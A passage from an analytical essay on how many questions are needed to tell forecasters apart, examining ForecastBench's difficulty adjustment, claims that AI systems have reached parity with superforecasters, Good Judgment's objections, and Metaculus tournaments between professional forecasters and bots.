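Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, made a similar point about states: a random guesser doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. If 40 states are safe, a coin has less than one chance in a trillion of calling them all, so a single election is enough to show that state forecasts beat coin flips. But anyone who remembers the last election can call the safe states too. Morris therefore suggests a tougher benchmark, which predicts that each state will vote as it did last time, with some noise. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed a test in betting markets, where he suspects that a trader who treated outcomes as coin flips would lose a great deal of money.

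Gelman also questions why the better forecaster should need a 95% chance of being ahead. That requirement is less demanding than an ordinary significance test. It requires an expected lead of about 1.6 standard deviations, while a two-sided 5% test with 80% power requires 2.8, and therefore about three times as many elections.

The remaining disagreement is about the stated probabilities. Grimmer and colleagues accept that the models teach us something about politics, but see no way to know whether a 60% chance of winning corresponds to anything real. Gelman calls this a slight overstatement, because data can rule out very bad forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016. A forecaster who said 70% would have given her loss 30 times the probability that a 99% forecast did. No single election could distinguish forecasts of 60% and 70% so sharply. Comparing predicted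 and actual vote margins doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model can predict the vote well on average and still misjudge how often large polling errors occur.

### Comparing scores on shared questions

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the natural comparison is the average difference between their scores on each question. A hard question raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions.

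For example, suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, a difference of −0.07. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.36, a difference of +0.13. The mean difference is

0.7 × (−0.07) + 0.3 × 0.13 = −0.01.

The two possible differences are 0.2 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.092. A two-sided 5% test has 80% power when the expected difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This requires

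n = (2.80 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 660

independent events. With cross-entropy, the number is about 690. After only 100 events, the forecaster who says 60% still has the better average squared error about 12% of the time.

| The two forecasts, when the truth is 70% | Mean difference in squared error | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 70% and 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
| 70% and 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |

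If the two forecasters answered different questions of the same kind, the same chance outcomes would no longer affect both scores. The variances of their scores would add, and detecting the same difference of 0.01 would take about 3,300 questions per forecaster. If one set of questions were also harder than the other, adding more questions would not by itself correct the comparison.

Dependence raises these numbers further. If the 660 events came in groups of ten, such as ten questions about the same war, and the score differences within each group had a correlation of 0.1, each group would provide as much information as 5.3 independent events. The comparison would then need about 1,250 questions.

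### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI systems and people, including superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records in earlier tournaments. Every two weeks, the contest poses 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

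*ForecastBench* (2025) reported its first results on 422 outcomes for dataset questions and 76 for market questions. It scored unresolved market questions against the current crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, while new AI systems keep entering and answer new questions, so comparing the two groups requires adjusting for question difficulty.

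For dataset questions, the adjustment assumes that each score is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise, and estimates both effects from all the scores together. It can use a forecaster who answered both old and new questions to compare two others who have no questions in common.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | |
| Older model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
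| Newer model | | 0.12 |

The newer model scored 0.04 worse than the superforecasters, but the older model also scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones. The superforecasters beat the older model by 0.05 on the 2024 questions, and the newer model beat it by the same margin on the 2026 questions, so the two are equal after the adjustment.

This assumes the older model is equally good at both sets of questions. If half of its decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 questions would be only 0.02 harder, and the newer model would really be 0.02 worse than the superforecasters. ForecastBench therefore stops using models to estimate difficulty more than a year after their training data ends. Comparing forecasters through the older model also adds noise, since an error in either comparison with it carries over to the final one.

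For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Subtracting the difficulty from a forecaster's score keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster's own forecast can't change it. Someone who submits the market price has an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

The adjustment doesn't remove all the effects of difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts of market questions and found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.1 therefore favours forecasters who happened to get questions with large market errors. Dominus estimates that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their adjusted score only slightly, from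 −0.0173 to −0.0179.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted squared error of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The gap of 0.02 was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation of their scores reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

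GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on intermediate models. Suppose each event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 56%. Their expected squared errors also differ by about 0.02, and detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 330 independent questions answered by both.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. Combining forecasts generally helps. If an event happens after one person says 60% and another says 80%, their average squared error is 0.10, but a combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Leading AI entries have since begun to combine several models' forecasts, which makes the comparison more even.

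### The finding of likely parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about unprecedented events.

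A high p-value doesn't establish equality, just as passing a calibration test doesn't establish calibration. The institute's main caveats are that its human baseline dates from 2024, that the extrapolation to new questions grows less reliable with time, and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It also considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI, because the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

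Dominus's figures for market questions from August 2026 show how large the uncertainty is. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score on market questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

Cassi's lead is 0.005. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.009 each, and since the questions were different, the standard error of the lead is about 0.012. The true lead could plausibly be anything from −0.02 to +0.03, a range that includes a superforecaster advantage as large as the gap reported in 2025. To show that the two differ by less than 0.01, we would need about six times as many questions, even if the measured difference were zero.

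Dependent outcomes also affect the overall score. It gives the market questions as a group the same weight as the dataset questions, so each of the superforecasters' 57 market outcomes counts as much as about nine of their 521 dataset outcomes. One dataset question can also produce up to eight outcomes, because forecasters predict the same series for several dates. If the errors for eight dates had a correlation of 0.5, they would measure a forecaster's average error less precisely than two independent errors would.

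ForecastBench's published scale, the Brier Index, makes small changes hard to interpret. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduced the index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average squared error). The index doesn't change the rankings, but it turns a straight trend in squared error into a curve, so the extrapolated date of parity depends partly on the scale. The institute first described the index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. For a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |s − y|), which rewards exaggeration as absolute error does.

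The index also moves when the questions change. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The index fell because its scale includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it argues that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with a snapshot of people from 2024. Those people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

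An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. On average, about eight people answered each question, while even a basic client job involves at least 16. The superforecasters had also not seen the types of dataset questions or their sources before, whereas AI developers can now study both.

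These are good reasons not to read the result as a comparison with the best that teams of superforecasters can do. But they don't show that such teams would still be ahead, since nobody has tested them on these questions. Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the decision of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve sets rates only about eight times a year, so this record is even shorter than the one on ForecastBench, and one correct forecast of 100% improves on 92% by just 0.0064 in squared error.

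Good Judgment also warns against relying on early results. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four still did. With many entries, some will be ahead by luck at any given time. But by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck.

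Another objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In ForecastBench's own tests, seeing the price typically improved a model's Brier Index by about 16 points, according to Dominus. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations, so access to prices doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a good score on market questions may show little skill beyond the market's.

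Dominus therefore tested which of 527 entries beat the market price on the due date. 442 entries did significantly worse on average, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair because others had singled out these two beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked high on the same leaderboard, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

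The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but appears not to have published any results from it by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old flaws unless its design changes. Even with the same design, having people and current AI systems answer the same questions would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

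In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of ten bots built on language models, and both teams answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, because picking them by their scores on the shared questions would reward luck. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × log(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. This is the scaled difference between their cross-entropies, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

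| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In July 2026, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had won by large margins, but the two results from 2026 have made that argument outdated.

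*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, based on 99 shared questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The interval implies a standard error of 1.8 points, so the tournament could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Detecting a true difference of 1.25 points with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 tournaments of this size.

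The summer result looks even closer to a tie, but it is less precise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the difference of 0.26 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6.6 to 6.1. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). The four best individual forecasters in summer were all professionals, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

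AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. On 20 August 2026, while the summer cup was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete, though he also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

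In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, citing the cup and ForecastBench. The evidence supports rough equality better than a lead for AI. Finishing first among many entrants on one set of questions depends partly on luck. In Metaculus's direct comparison, the professionals were still slightly ahead, though by much less than the margin of error.
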